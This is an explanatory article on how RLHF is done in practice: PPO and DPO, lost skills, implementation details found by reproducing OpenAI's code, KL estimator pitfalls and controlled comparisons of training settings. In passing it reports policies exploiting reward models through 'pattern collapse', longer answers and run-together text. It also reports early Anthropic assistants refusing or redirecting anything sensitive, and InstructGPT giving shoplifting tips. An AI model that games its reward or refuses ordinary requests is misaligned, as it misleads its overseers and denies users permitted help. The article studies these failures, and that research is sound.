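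Ouyang and colleagues tried a seemingly simpler remedy on their 1.3-billion-parameter model: a stronger KL penalty, to keep the policy closer to the original model. Even with the penalty coefficient β at 2.0, a hundred times their usual value, SQuAD and DROP scores did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. The recovery was probably incomplete because the penalty applies only to the policy's answers to its training prompts, so it does not directly protect the model's behavior on other kinds of text.

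Adding the pretraining text doubled the training time, although the whole run still took only 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. It also made PPO less sensitive to the learning rate and hardly changed labelers' ratings. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the model gave true and informative answers 69% of the time when trained with the pretraining text and 75% without it, compared with 25% for GPT-3.

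The protection also weakened with longer training. When the group trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model for twice as long, its scores on DROP and SQuAD started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below them.

Anthropic's results were different. Bai and colleagues used no pretraining text during reinforcement learning, and their two largest models improved on every standard test they tried except TriviaQA. Only the smaller models lost skills, and their losses were severe. Bai and colleagues cautioned that almost all of their feedback was on outputs from 52-billion-parameter models, so the smaller models were learning from unfamiliar text.

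Model size can't fully explain the difference, because OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model lost skills too. The choice of tests may matter more. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic mostly used multiple-choice questions, while OpenAI found its largest losses on tasks where the model had to write the answer. But the two groups' results also differ on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test. OpenAI's largest model fell from 79% to 76% after PPO without pretraining text, while Anthropic's largest models improved. The cause is still unknown because neither group tried the other's training method.

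Bai and colleagues also applied RLHF to models that had trained on Python code, using feedback that contained almost no programming. The largest model solved somewhat more programming problems afterward, but the original code model did slightly better than the RLHF model when the prompt included a couple of examples. This result shows that RLHF can leave a specialized skill intact, but it is weak evidence that RLHF adds one.

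By the definitions above, the problem of lost skills counts as reduced, because adding pretraining text measurably helped but did not restore every score.

The KL penalty could not protect skills, but it still affected quality. Ouyang and colleagues found that labelers rated policies poorly when the penalty's coefficient, β, was 0 or 2, and highest when it was around 0.01 to 0.02. Bai and colleagues set β to 0.001 and suspected that the penalty was unnecessary. At that value, a policy 100 nats from its starting point would lose only 0.1 points of reward. Both groups used the raw Bradley–Terry score as the reward, so a difference in reward scale doesn't explain the disagreement.

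### Evasive answers

InstructGPT sometimes hedged when a plain answer would have been better. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could predict this accurately and listed factors such as the cannonball's weight. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the model hedged because they had told labelers to reward answers that acknowledged the limits of its knowledge. But they had not trained it to refuse harmful requests. Labelers prioritized helpfulness to the user during training, and InstructGPT gave tips on shoplifting when asked.

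Anthropic trained its assistants to be harmless and encountered a more serious form of evasion. Early policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

Bai and colleagues traced this to the way they had collected the harmlessness data. Crowdworkers tried to provoke the model into harmful behavior and, at each turn, chose the *more* harmful of two replies, which then became part of the conversation. The reward model was trained to prefer the other reply, which taught it what to avoid. But because the conversations got worse as they went on, the data contained few examples of a really good response to a harmful request. A refusal was enough for a high score, and it was easy to learn because the policy only had to recognize a sensitive prompt.

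The scores fit this account. The policy's replies to prompts designed to provoke harm scored near the top of the range in the training data, while its replies to ordinary requests scored well within that range. The researchers concluded that they had optimized too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. They did not test this explanation by collecting the data differently and retraining.

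Their immediate fix was to use a larger share of ordinary requests during reinforcement learning. This only partly solved the problem, and traces of it remained in the sample conversations they published. They proposed later having crowdworkers choose the best reply, so that the model could learn to explain why a request is harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it. They called such a model a "hostage negotiator". These comparisons are hard to collect. In early trials, some crowdworkers were confused by having to provoke harmful behavior while choosing the least harmful reply.

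Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, and better data would not remove that conflict. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance at predicting harmlessness choices, and vice versa. Large reward models performed better when trained on a mixture of the two. When the group gave harmlessness ten times as much weight in the loss, a 13-million-parameter reward model lost 7.4% of its accuracy on helpfulness, while a 52-billion-parameter model lost 1.5%.

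Touvron and colleagues trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. Each could then learn a consistent preference without inferring from the prompt which standard applied. But the policy is still trained to maximize a single number, so developers have to decide how to combine the two scores. A rule that favors safety too often can bring back the evasive answers.

### Less reinforcement learning

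Meta also reduced its reliance on PPO. For Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues began with rejection sampling, which trains the policy on its own best-of-N outputs. Each update is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, so it needs no value network or advantage estimates. They applied PPO only afterward, to the resulting model.

For Llama 3, Meta dropped PPO and used direct preference optimization (DPO) instead. DPO trains the policy on the labelers' comparisons with the loss

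loss = −log σ( β log(π(A)/ρ(A)) − β log(π(B)/ρ(B)) )

where A is the preferred answer and B the rejected one. This is the Bradley–Terry loss for a reward model, but with the policy's own probabilities in place of the rewards. An answer counts as better to the extent that the policy has become more likely than the reference model to produce it. The policy doesn't have to generate anything during this stage, and the value network disappears together with its problems.

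DPO introduced its own instabilities. Its loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so training can lower it even while the preferred answer becomes less likely, as long as the probability of the rejected one falls faster. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that, to stabilize training, Meta added a term that keeps up the probability of the preferred answer and left formatting tokens out of the loss. Those tokens occur in both answers, so the loss would otherwise push their probability up and down at the same time.

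*LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, reports that Meta switched to DPO after also exploring PPO and finding that DPO needed less computation for large models and performed better. That result holds for Meta's data, models and PPO settings, but a laboratory with a better-tuned PPO pipeline might have reached the opposite conclusion.

It is also hard to tell which part of such a recipe produced the improvement. Llama 3's post-training ran in several rounds, each combining new human comparisons, supervised fine-tuning on a changing mix of data, rejection sampling and DPO. A good final model shows that the combination works, but only runs that leave out one part at a time (ablations) could show which parts were necessary, or whether the improvement came mainly from better data. Similarly, if a model no longer repeats itself or loses skills, readers can't tell without ablations which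 change fixed the problem, or whether it would return if another developer copied only half of the recipe.

Llama 3 kept the reward model. In each round, the latest policy typically generated 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, and the reward model selected one for supervised fine-tuning. By the best-of-N formula, choosing among 10 answers shifts the output distribution by at most 1.4 nats, and choosing among 30 by at most 2.4. Both are much smaller than the 14 nats that Stiennon and colleagues reached with PPO, so a single round gives the policy little opportunity to exploit the reward model's errors. The shifts can add up over several rounds, however, and any preference the reward model has wrongly learned, such as one for longer answers, affects the training data each time.

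## What reproducing the code revealed

OpenAI released code for its 2019 language-model experiments, so outside engineers could check details that the paper left out. Shengyi Huang, Tianlin Liu and Leandro von Werra rewrote that code in newer software and compared the two versions in Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023). *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) then reproduced OpenAI's 2020 summarization results and listed 25 details of the pipeline. Several of these details can ruin a training run without causing an error message.

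### Matching the original results

The 2019 code was hard to run. Some of OpenAI's stored data was corrupted or missing, and the code ran on only one type of rented machine, which had eight 32-gigabyte graphics processors. The Hugging Face group substituted similar data and ran both the original code and its reproduction on the two style tasks, cheerful and descriptive writing. The learning curves were nearly identical.

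The matching curves are good evidence that the new code behaves like the old code, but a faithful copy also includes the original's mistakes. The group suspected a mistake in the data shuffling, which used the same random seed in every parallel process. The curves also can't show which details were necessary.

In the 2024 study, Huang and colleagues trained Pythia, a family of open language models, at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, with four random seeds for each size. They used one learning rate for all three stages, whereas Stiennon and colleagues had searched for a good rate at each stage. Larger models won more often against the human-written summaries, and the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy won nearly 80% of the time. The two larger sizes also beat OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model.

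GPT-3.5 judged these comparisons. PPO made the summaries longer, and longer summaries won more often, which could reflect either better coverage or a bias toward length in the judge. But PPO summaries also beat supervised ones of similar length, so length doesn't explain the whole gain.

### Where an answer starts and stops

Graphics processors handle texts in batches. All texts in a batch must have the same length, so software adds padding tokens to the shorter ones. The language model receives a number for each token's position. If three padding tokens come before a sentence and the software counts them, the model treats the first word as the fourth, and its predictions change.

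OpenAI's code skipped padding when it numbered the tokens. To get the same result with Hugging Face's library, the engineers had to supply corrected position numbers when computing probabilities but not when generating text, because the generation function already corrects them. They warned in a code comment that generation collapsed when they supplied the numbers there too.

Padding can also stop a model from learning to end its answers. GPT-2 has no padding token, so programmers often reuse the token that marks the end of a text. Supervised fine-tuning ignores padding, so it then ignores the real end marker too. Huang and colleagues warned that a model trained this way often keeps writing past the point where its summary should end. They used a separate padding token, and their final models always learned to stop. An earlier tutorial, Weights & Biases' *Implementing RLHF*, used the end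 marker as padding in its reward model.

The end marker also determines where to read the reward. A reward model outputs a number at every token, but the 2024 pipeline trained only the one at the end marker to represent the reward. In one example, the number was 0.65 at the end marker, 0.24 one token earlier and −1.83 two tokens earlier, so reading the wrong position would change the reward considerably.

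A summary with no end marker therefore has no valid score. Huang and colleagues gave such summaries a fixed reward of −1, as they suspected OpenAI had done. The 2019 style tasks similarly gave a reward of −1 to any continuation with no period between its 16th and 24th tokens.

A fixed penalty of −1 for unfinished answers works only if finished answers usually score higher. In one of the 2024 examples, the largest reward model gave a supervised model's complete summary −3.4, so leaving off the ending would have raised its reward. A PPO model's summary of the same post scored 2.9. The policies still learned to finish, perhaps because a good complete summary earned much more than −1.

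### Probabilities that have to match

PPO's probability ratio and the KL penalty both assume that the software computes probabilities in the same way as it samples text.

PPO needs the probabilities the model used to sample each token, and these depend on the temperature. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. The software divides the logits by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so a temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even likelier. For example, two tokens with logits of 2 and 1 have probabilities of 73% and 27% at a temperature of 1, but 81% and 19% at 0.7, the value Ziegler and colleagues used for their style tasks. Code that samples at 0.7 but skips the division when computing probabilities gives PPO the first pair instead of the second. In an informal test, the Hugging Face group found that this mistake made the KL divergence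 rise faster than expected and performance deteriorate.

Dropout causes a similar problem. It randomly switches off parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting, so the same weights give the same text different probabilities on each pass. PPO's probability ratio should be exactly 1 before the first update, but dropout changes it and also makes the KL penalty unreliable. Both reproductions followed OpenAI in turning dropout off.

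### Rescaling rewards

The 2019 code rescales the reward model's scores twice, before and after training it. If the raw scores for the starting model's outputs have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the new score is

r′ = (r − μ)/σ

If σ is 3, a 3-point gap between two answers shrinks to 1 point, so the same KL coefficient β has three times as much influence.

Huang and colleagues only shifted the scores, as Stiennon and colleagues had done. For each post, Weights & Biases instead subtracted the score of the human-written summary. All these groups called their version normalization.

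PPO code often does more rescaling during training, in a step called whitening. The 2019 code divided each batch of rewards by its standard deviation but kept the mean. For advantages, it also shifted the mean to 0. When the 2024 group compared runs with and without reward whitening, the runs with it produced shorter summaries that scored worse with GPT-3.5 as the judge. Summaries of similar length were about equally good with or without it, so whitening seems to have affected mainly length.

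The value network also needs a sensible starting point. OpenAI's 2019 code set the weights of the network's last layer to zero, so its first predictions were all 0. Random weights would have added noise to the first advantage estimates. The 2024 group initialized the value network with the reward model's weights, as Stiennon and colleagues had done.

Published papers can leave implementation details unclear. According to both reproductions, the 2020 paper gives the spread of the reward model's initial last-layer weights as 1/(d + 1), where d is the network's width, but the code uses 1/√(d + 1). When d is 1,280, these values are 0.0008 and 0.028. Both reproductions call this a typo, although the two formulas would agree if the paper meant the variance and the code uses the standard deviation.

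### The KL penalty, one token at a time

The KL penalty on a whole answer, β log(π/ρ), is the sum of the penalties on its tokens, so the code can penalize each token separately and add the reward model's score at the last token.

The Hugging Face post gives an example with a three-token answer. After one update, the policy's log-probabilities differ from the reference model's by −0.3315, −0.0426 and 0.6351. With a score of 0.4 and β at 0.15, the starting value in the style tasks, the rewards are

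- first token: −0.15 × (−0.3315) = 0.050
- second token: −0.15 × (−0.0426) = 0.006
- third token: 0.4 − 0.15 × 0.6351 = 0.305

They add up to 0.361. The first two tokens get a small bonus because the policy has become less likely than the reference model to produce them. A bonus is possible because the KL divergence is an average over many samples, and individual terms can be negative even though the true average never is.

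The post omits the minus sign from the penalty. Without it, the three rewards would be −0.050, −0.006 and 0.495, and training would reward the policy for moving away from the reference model. The formula from Ziegler and colleagues includes the minus sign, and the matching learning curves suggest that the mistake is only in the post's text. A programmer who copied the printed line would flip the sign of the penalty but not the reward, whereas OpenAI's 2019 bug flipped both.

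With a fixed β, runs with different random seeds can end at quite different KL divergences. For some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore adjusted β after each batch to steer the policy toward a target:

e = clip((KL − target)/target, −0.2, 0.2)

new β = β × (1 + 0.1e)

Suppose the target is 6 nats, as in the style tasks, and the policy is at 12. The relative error is 1, which the clip reduces to 0.2, so β grows by 2% per update. If the policy stays there, β doubles after about 35 updates, since 1.02^35 ≈ 2. A style run had 2 million samples in batches of 1,024, or about 1,950 updates, so doubling takes less than 2% of the run.

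The clip prevents large swings in β, but it also limits how strongly the controller can respond to a large KL divergence. A divergence of 60 nats raises β by the same 2% as one of 7.2 nats, so the controller can correct a slow drift but not a sudden jump.

### Two optimizers called Adam

The most surprising detail in the 2023 post concerns Adam, the algorithm that turns gradients into updates to the network's weights. Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's size. It adds a small number ε to the divisor, which prevents division by zero and shrinks the updates to weights with tiny gradients.

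OpenAI's code used the TensorFlow library, and the new version used PyTorch. Both libraries have an Adam optimizer with a setting for ε, but they add ε at different points in the calculation. As a result, PyTorch's effective ε at step t is smaller by a factor of

√(1 − 0.999^t)

where 0.999 is Adam's usual decay rate for the size estimate. At the first step, PyTorch's effective ε is about 32 times smaller than TensorFlow's. At step 100 it is still about 3 times smaller, and the difference later disappears.

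If ε and a weight's first gradient are both 0.00001, TensorFlow changes the weight by 3% of the learning rate, while PyTorch changes it by 50%. With a gradient of 0.001, the changes are 76% and 99%. PyTorch therefore makes much larger early changes than TensorFlow to weights with very small gradients.

The Hugging Face group recorded the prompts, answers and rewards from the original program and trained on them with each optimizer. They also wrote a PyTorch version that uses TensorFlow's formula. The table shows how far the policy had moved after the first two epochs.

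| Measure | TensorFlow | PyTorch | PyTorch with TensorFlow's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL divergence from the old policy | 0.00037 | 0.00237 | 0.00037 |
| Share of ratios clipped by PPO | 0.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Largest probability ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Smallest probability ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

With standard PyTorch, the KL divergence was about 6 times as large, and PPO clipped over 4 times as often. Clipping did not keep the ratios between 0.8 and 1.2, because it only removes the incentive to move further and does not undo a large step.

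The optimizer made little difference to the results with the smallest GPT-2. With the largest, GPT-2 XL, the early updates were more aggressive, and in one run the KL divergence from the reference model reached 17.5 nats, almost three times the target. The adaptive controller could raise β by only about 2% per batch in response. These measurements come from a few runs on simple tasks, but the matched inputs and the corrected PyTorch version make it unusually clear that the optimizer was the cause.

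### What the reproductions could not recover or fix

The 2023 group could not reproduce OpenAI's summarization results. Training took almost four days on a machine that cost $31 an hour, or about $3,000 per run. The reward rose, but the policy did not learn to copy whole sentences as Ziegler and colleagues' summarizers had. The group called the training brittle and concluded that the policy had overfitted somehow.

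Ziegler and colleagues had released code only for labels collected in advance and for a 124-million-parameter model. Their main summarizers were about six times larger and used labels collected during training. The single attempt to reproduce the behavior could therefore have failed because of a difference in the setup, the replacement data or an undiscovered error.

The 2024 group got summarization to work, but two of its smallest policies, with 1 billion parameters each, failed badly. Their KL divergence from the reference model reached about 50 and 85 nats, and they wrote long strings of words without spaces, such as "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". GPT-3.5 chose their summaries over the human-written ones less than 20% of the time.

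Huang and colleagues pointed out that the optimization had succeeded. The two runs reached a higher penalized reward than the others, even though a divergence of 85 nats subtracts 4.25 points at their β of 0.05. The reward model was the weak part. The 1-billion-parameter version matched human choices on 63% of held-out comparisons, against 69% for the largest, and it agreed with GPT-3.5 only about 40% of the time. Careful code prevents accidental damage, but it can also help a policy exploit a poor reward model.

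The same study compared ordinary reward models with the implicit ones that direct preference optimization (DPO) learns. Trained on the same data in the same order, the DPO models predicted human choices less accurately than the ordinary reward models at all three model sizes. The rewards that DPO assigned to preferred answers also generally fell during training. This confirms, with open code, that a policy can become less likely to give the preferred answers while its DPO loss improves. The group suspected several causes, including DPO's use of every token in the loss, but did not separate their effects.

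### KL penalties with the wrong gradient

OpenAI's early code computed the KL penalty as a number and subtracted it from the reward. Some later libraries put an estimate of the KL divergence directly into the loss and let the software differentiate it, an approach that GRPO popularized. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) showed that differentiating this estimate usually gives the wrong gradient. Tang and Munos found the problem in widely used projects, including TRL and Open Instruct. They also cited the 2019 release as an example, but the formula from Ziegler and colleagues puts the penalty in the reward.

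The KL divergence is an average over the policy's own answers. Changing the policy's weights changes both the log-ratio for each answer and how often the policy gives that answer. Differentiating an estimate from fixed samples captures only the change in the log-ratio.

Libraries mostly use two estimates:

K1 = log(π/ρ)

K3 = log(π/ρ) + ρ/π − 1

K1 and K3 both equal the KL divergence on average, and K3 is usually less noisy. But differentiating them does not necessarily give the correct gradient. Suppose a policy chooses between two tokens and gives the first a probability of 80%, while the reference model gives it 50%. The true gradient of the KL divergence with respect to the first token's logit is 0.22. Differentiating K1 gives 0 on average, so the penalty adds noise but does not pull the policy back toward the reference model. Differentiating K3 gives 0.30 on average, which is the gradient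 of the KL divergence with the two models swapped.

At 55% instead of 80%, the true gradient and the K3 gradient are both about 0.05, so the error hardly matters when the policy is close to the reference model. Tang and Munos saw the same pattern in real models. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on math problems, K3 in the loss gave about the same trade-off between reward and KL divergence as the correct gradient. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a very different 70-billion-parameter one, the correct gradient steadily reduced the KL divergence, but K3 made little progress.

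RLHF can produce KL divergences large enough for this to matter. Stiennon and colleagues' largest policy reached 14 nats over summaries of at most 48 tokens, an average of at least 0.29 nats per token. The two-token example at 80% has a KL divergence of only 0.19 nats.

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested both estimates in both places. They trained two models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, on math problems with several values of β.

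| Estimate and place | Average gradient | Result in training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable, with the best scores of the four |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable in many runs |
| K3 in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| K3 in the loss | Wrong | Stable, with lower scores than K1 in the reward |

OpenAI used K1 in the reward from the start. With β at 0.05, this method beat K3 in the loss by an average of 6% on math tests and 19% on science tests for one model, and by 16% and 4% for the other. The reward in these experiments came from a program that checked answers, not from a reward model trained on human choices. A stronger penalty also lowered scores throughout, and K3 in the loss can apply a stronger penalty than K1 at the same β, as in the two-token example. Some of the gap may therefore come from the strength of the penalty rather than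 the error itself.

Shah and colleagues listed the settings that select the correct version in three popular libraries, but users can still choose a faulty combination without seeing an error. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) proposes another estimator that is correct on average and reduces the noise in both the divergence and its gradient.

### Two programs, two sets of probabilities

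Current systems often use one program to generate answers quickly and another to train the policy. Even with the same weights, the two can give a token different probabilities because they round numbers and order calculations differently. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) identifies two consequences. The gradient is biased because the answers come from a slightly different policy than the one being trained, and the finished model may perform worse because users get its answers from the generation program rather than the one used to train it.

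Small differences can add up over a long answer. If the programs' log-probabilities differ by 0.001 per token, always in the same direction, their probabilities for a 1,000-token answer differ by a factor of 2.7. If the direction varies randomly, the differences mostly cancel.

The mismatch can also affect PPO's ratio, as dropout does. Suppose the generation program gives a token a probability of 10% and the training program gives it 12%. If PPO uses the first figure as the old probability, the ratio is already 1.2 before any update, which is the usual clipping limit. If the training program recomputes the old probability, the ratio starts at 1 and looks healthy, but the sample still came from the wrong distribution. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore separates the two effects:

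new training probability / generation probability = (new training / old training) × (old training / generation)

PPO clips the first factor on the right. The second factor measures the mismatch, and developers can use it to reweight each token's contribution to the gradient. They usually cap the weight so that a few extreme tokens don't dominate. According to *FP8-RL* (2026), an uncorrected mismatch can destabilize training or make it collapse.

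Reweighting corrects the gradient, but the finished model still runs on different software from that used in training. Other developers therefore try to remove the mismatch itself. One approach replaces BF16, a common 16-bit number format, with FP16, which has three more bits of precision and so makes rounding errors eight times smaller. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes how to make both programs perform identical calculations. In ordinary BF16 training on grade-school math problems, the KL divergence between the two programs stayed above zero throughout. With matched calculations, the divergence disappeared, and the model learned faster and earned higher rewards.

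*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists further fixes, including higher precision in the last layer. Most of this research concerns math and reasoning tasks, so it does not show how much the mismatch harmed RLHF on human preferences. But the mismatch can occur in any RLHF pipeline that uses separate programs for generation and training.

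Turning off dropout and using a separate padding token permanently fix some silent bugs where developers adopt them, but faster software and new loss functions have introduced others. Two simple checks can reveal some of these errors. Before the first update, the policy and the reference model are identical, so their KL divergence should be 0 and PPO's ratio should be 1. Later, a KL estimate that stays negative over many samples suggests that the answers did not come from the policy whose probabilities the software computed. Neither check detects K1 in the loss, because the logged KL divergence is correct even though the penalty has no average effect on the policy.

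## What controlled comparisons of training settings found

Code that reproduces a published result may still contain steps that do nothing useful. To find out which steps matter, researchers change one setting and keep the rest the same. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) did this for PPO on simulated robots, before most of the work on language models. It compared PPO with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), an older algorithm that directly limits the KL divergence of each update. The standard PPO code also contained nine additions that the PPO paper barely mentioned or left out, such as rescaling the rewards and gradually lowering the learning rate.

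On a hopping robot, PPO averaged 2,513 points with the additions and 2,142 without them. TRPO averaged 2,466 with similar additions and 2,043 without. The additions raised the average by about 400 points, while switching algorithms changed it by at most 99. Each average came from at least 80 trained agents, far more than anyone can afford to train with large language models.

PPO without clipping still scored 2,371, although Schulman and colleagues had seen performance collapse without it. Engstrom and colleagues had searched for the combination of additions that worked best with this version, so the additions may have supplied the stability that clipping was supposed to provide. These results might not carry over to RLHF, because an RLHF policy starts as a competent language model, while a robot's controller starts from random weights.

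### Rising rewards and collapsing text

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) reports similar tests on a 7-billion-parameter Chinese language model. The first used plain PPO and 28,000 prompts. The reward rose and the training loss converged smoothly, but neither people nor GPT-4 judged the answers to be better. The policy had learned to repeat a few patterns that the reward model overrated, a failure the paper calls "pattern collapse".

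The reward and the loss gave no warning because both depend on the reward model that the policy was exploiting. Three other measurements did change when the collapse began:

- The KL divergence from the reference model rose.
- The answers became longer.
- The policy's perplexity fell. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about each next token, and a policy that repeats a fixed pattern is almost certain.

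The distribution of rewards also changed shape, with a long tail of unusual scores.

Zheng and colleagues then tried common remedies, mostly on a subset of their data and in runs they stopped once the pattern was clear.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Dividing rewards by their running standard deviation | Much the same course as plain PPO |
| Centering, rescaling and clipping rewards | Stable for a while, but signs of a later collapse |
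| Rescaling and clipping advantages | Similar to clipping rewards, but harder to tune |
| KL penalty with β at 0.05 | Lasting stability |
| Bonus for varied output (entropy bonus) | Failed when one threshold changed by 10% |
| Different limits for PPO's own clipping | Little effect, and less stable than a KL penalty |
| Training the value network before the policy | Steadier early training |
| Starting the value network from the supervised model, not the reward model | Similar final results |
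| Skipping supervised fine-tuning | Severe loss of language ability |

Reward rescaling had mattered for robots but made little difference here. The KL penalty mattered most, although Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had suspected they could do without it. One possible reason for the difference is that Anthropic's largest reward models were much bigger and may have been harder to exploit. Neither group tested this.

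Zheng and colleagues used these results to assemble a recipe called PPO-max. It rescales and clips rewards using their past mean and variance, then subtracts a KL penalty. The value network starts as a copy of the reward model and trains alone before policy training begins. PPO-max also clips gradients and the value network's loss, keeps only a small store of recent samples, and mixes in pretraining text, as Ouyang and colleagues had done. The group trained with PPO-max for 10,000 steps without a collapse.

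Human judges compared an English model trained with PPO-max to the supervised model it started from. On prompts that invited harmful answers, they preferred the PPO-max model 62% of the time and the supervised model 5% of the time. On ordinary requests, the figures were 44% and 30%. These comparisons show that PPO-max works as a whole, but they can't show whether every component is necessary. Zheng and colleagues acknowledged that they had aimed for stability more than for the best final performance.

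### Three settings that mattered more for code than for conversation

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, started from basic PPO with batches of 64, then added advantage normalization (the same whitening as in OpenAI's 2019 code) and a larger batch. They also added a reference model that slowly follows the policy, because its weights are a moving average of the policy's.

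They tested the changes on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's published comparisons of assistant replies, and on two sets of programming problems, APPS and CodeContest. A separate reward model scored the conversations. For code, the table gives the share of problems solved with 5 attempts on APPS and 1,000 on CodeContest.

| Training | Conversation score | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition level | CodeContest |
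|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% | 12.0% |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% | 7.7% |
| + advantage normalization | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| + larger batch | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% | 21.4% |

On conversations, basic PPO achieved 94% of the total gain without the additions. On code, basic PPO did worse than no reinforcement learning in these three columns, but PPO with the additions did better. An engineer who tuned PPO only on conversations could conclude that these settings hardly matter.

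The reward may explain the difference. A program received 10 points if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. Suppose one program in ten passes and the value network predicts the average reward of 1 for every program. The raw advantages are then 9 for the correct program and −1 for the others. Normalization divides them by the standard deviation of 3, which gives 3 and −0.33, so the updates no longer depend on the arbitrary choice of 10 points.

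Larger batches help when success is rare. If 1% of programs pass, a batch of 64 contains no correct program 53% of the time, so the policy has nothing to imitate. A batch of 512 contains no correct program less than 1% of the time. Xu and colleagues did not test either mechanism separately.

The researchers wrote that the larger batch helped most, but in their table advantage normalization added more in all three code columns. The two effects are hard to separate because the researchers added the changes cumulatively. Normalization might have added less if the large batch had already been in place.

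The moving reference model also weakens the KL penalty. The policy is penalized only for moving away from its own recent average, so it can drift far from the original model over a long run. That drift is useful when tests check the result, as they do for code, but it is riskier with a learned reward model, and this risk can't be seen in the code results. The moving reference added only 0.002 to the conversation score.

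### PPO against DPO

With PPO tuned in this way, Xu and colleagues compared it with DPO. They argued that DPO has a blind spot because its loss covers only the answers in the comparison data. Suppose the reference model gives answers A and B half the time each and never gives answer C. Labelers have compared A with B and preferred A. If the policy gives A with probability a and B with probability b, the DPO loss is

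loss = log(1 + (b/a)^β)

The loss reaches its minimum whenever b is 0. A policy that gives A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time therefore has the minimum loss, although nobody judged C. PPO can't produce this policy, because its KL penalty becomes infinite for an answer that the reference model never gives. A real language model gives every answer some tiny probability, so in practice the penalty is large rather than infinite.

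A safety experiment by Xu and colleagues fits this argument. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on general instructions, then trained it on comparisons that favored safe answers. The share of safe answers rose from 42% to 55% with DPO and to 99.5% with PPO. When they fine-tuned the model on safe answers from the same dataset before DPO, so that its outputs resembled the comparison data, the share reached 72%.

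DPO caught up with PPO on safety, reaching a safety rate of 99.9%, after four rounds in which the policy generated new answers and a reward model labeled them. Its answers were still less helpful than PPO's, and this version needs a reward model and fresh outputs, both of which DPO was meant to avoid.

In ordinary conversation, the gap was smaller. GPT-4 rated PPO's replies better 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, with ties in the rest. Against DPO trained in repeated rounds, PPO won 36% to 28%. On CodeContest, DPO's success rate fell to 0% and the model wrote meaningless fragments of code, while PPO solved 22.4% of the test problems. But on APPS, a 7-billion-parameter model did slightly worse after PPO than after supervised fine-tuning alone.

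Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found a smaller advantage for PPO. They trained Tülu 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on five preference datasets with each algorithm and tested it on 11 benchmarks. PPO scored higher than DPO with every dataset, by 0.1 to 1.2 points out of 100 and by 0.7 on average. It scored 2.9 points higher in coding and 2.3 higher in safety, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness.

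For Llama 3, the paper's text says that DPO did better than PPO, but the reported averages are 64.1 for DPO and 64.9 for PPO. Either way, the difference is small enough that a laboratory could reasonably choose DPO, the cheaper method, as Meta did for Llama 3.

### Data against algorithm

Ivison and colleagues also varied the data, the reward model and the prompts. The supervised model averaged 56.8 before any of this training.

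| What changed | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Worst to best of 14 preference datasets, with DPO | 51.5 | 61.0 |
| DPO to PPO, on the best dataset | 61.0 | 62.2 |
| Reward model from 13 to 70 billion parameters | 62.2 | 62.8 |
| More math and coding prompts | 62.8 | 62.4 |

"Unpacking DPO and PPO" concluded that data quality matters most, followed by the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts. This ranking depends partly on which options were compared. The worst dataset came from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers vote on chatbots' answers, and training on it cut the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. The best two datasets were only 1.8 points apart, so a developer who already has good data may gain about as much from a better algorithm.

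The best dataset, UltraFeedback, is synthetic. It includes separate ratings for different qualities of each answer, and training on the average of those ratings gave a score of 61.0, compared with 60.3 for training on a single overall rating. Preference training improved truthfulness and instruction following by over 8 points in the best cases but hardly changed scores on factual knowledge.

Better reward models improved PPO-trained policies surprisingly little. When Ivison and colleagues used a reward model to pick the best of 16 answers, increasing its size from 13 to 70 billion parameters raised the average score from 56.9 to 61.1. When they used the reward models for PPO training, the same increase added only 0.6 points, mostly from better results on grade-school math. Training a reward model on a broader mix of data raised its score on a standard test of reward models from 61.0 to 79.8,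 but the policy trained with it was slightly worse.

Zheng and colleagues found something similar. Their reward model was about as accurate after a fifth of a pass through its data as after a full pass, but PPO runs that started from the earlier version went badly. Both results suggest that a reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons is a poor predictor of how well it will work in training.

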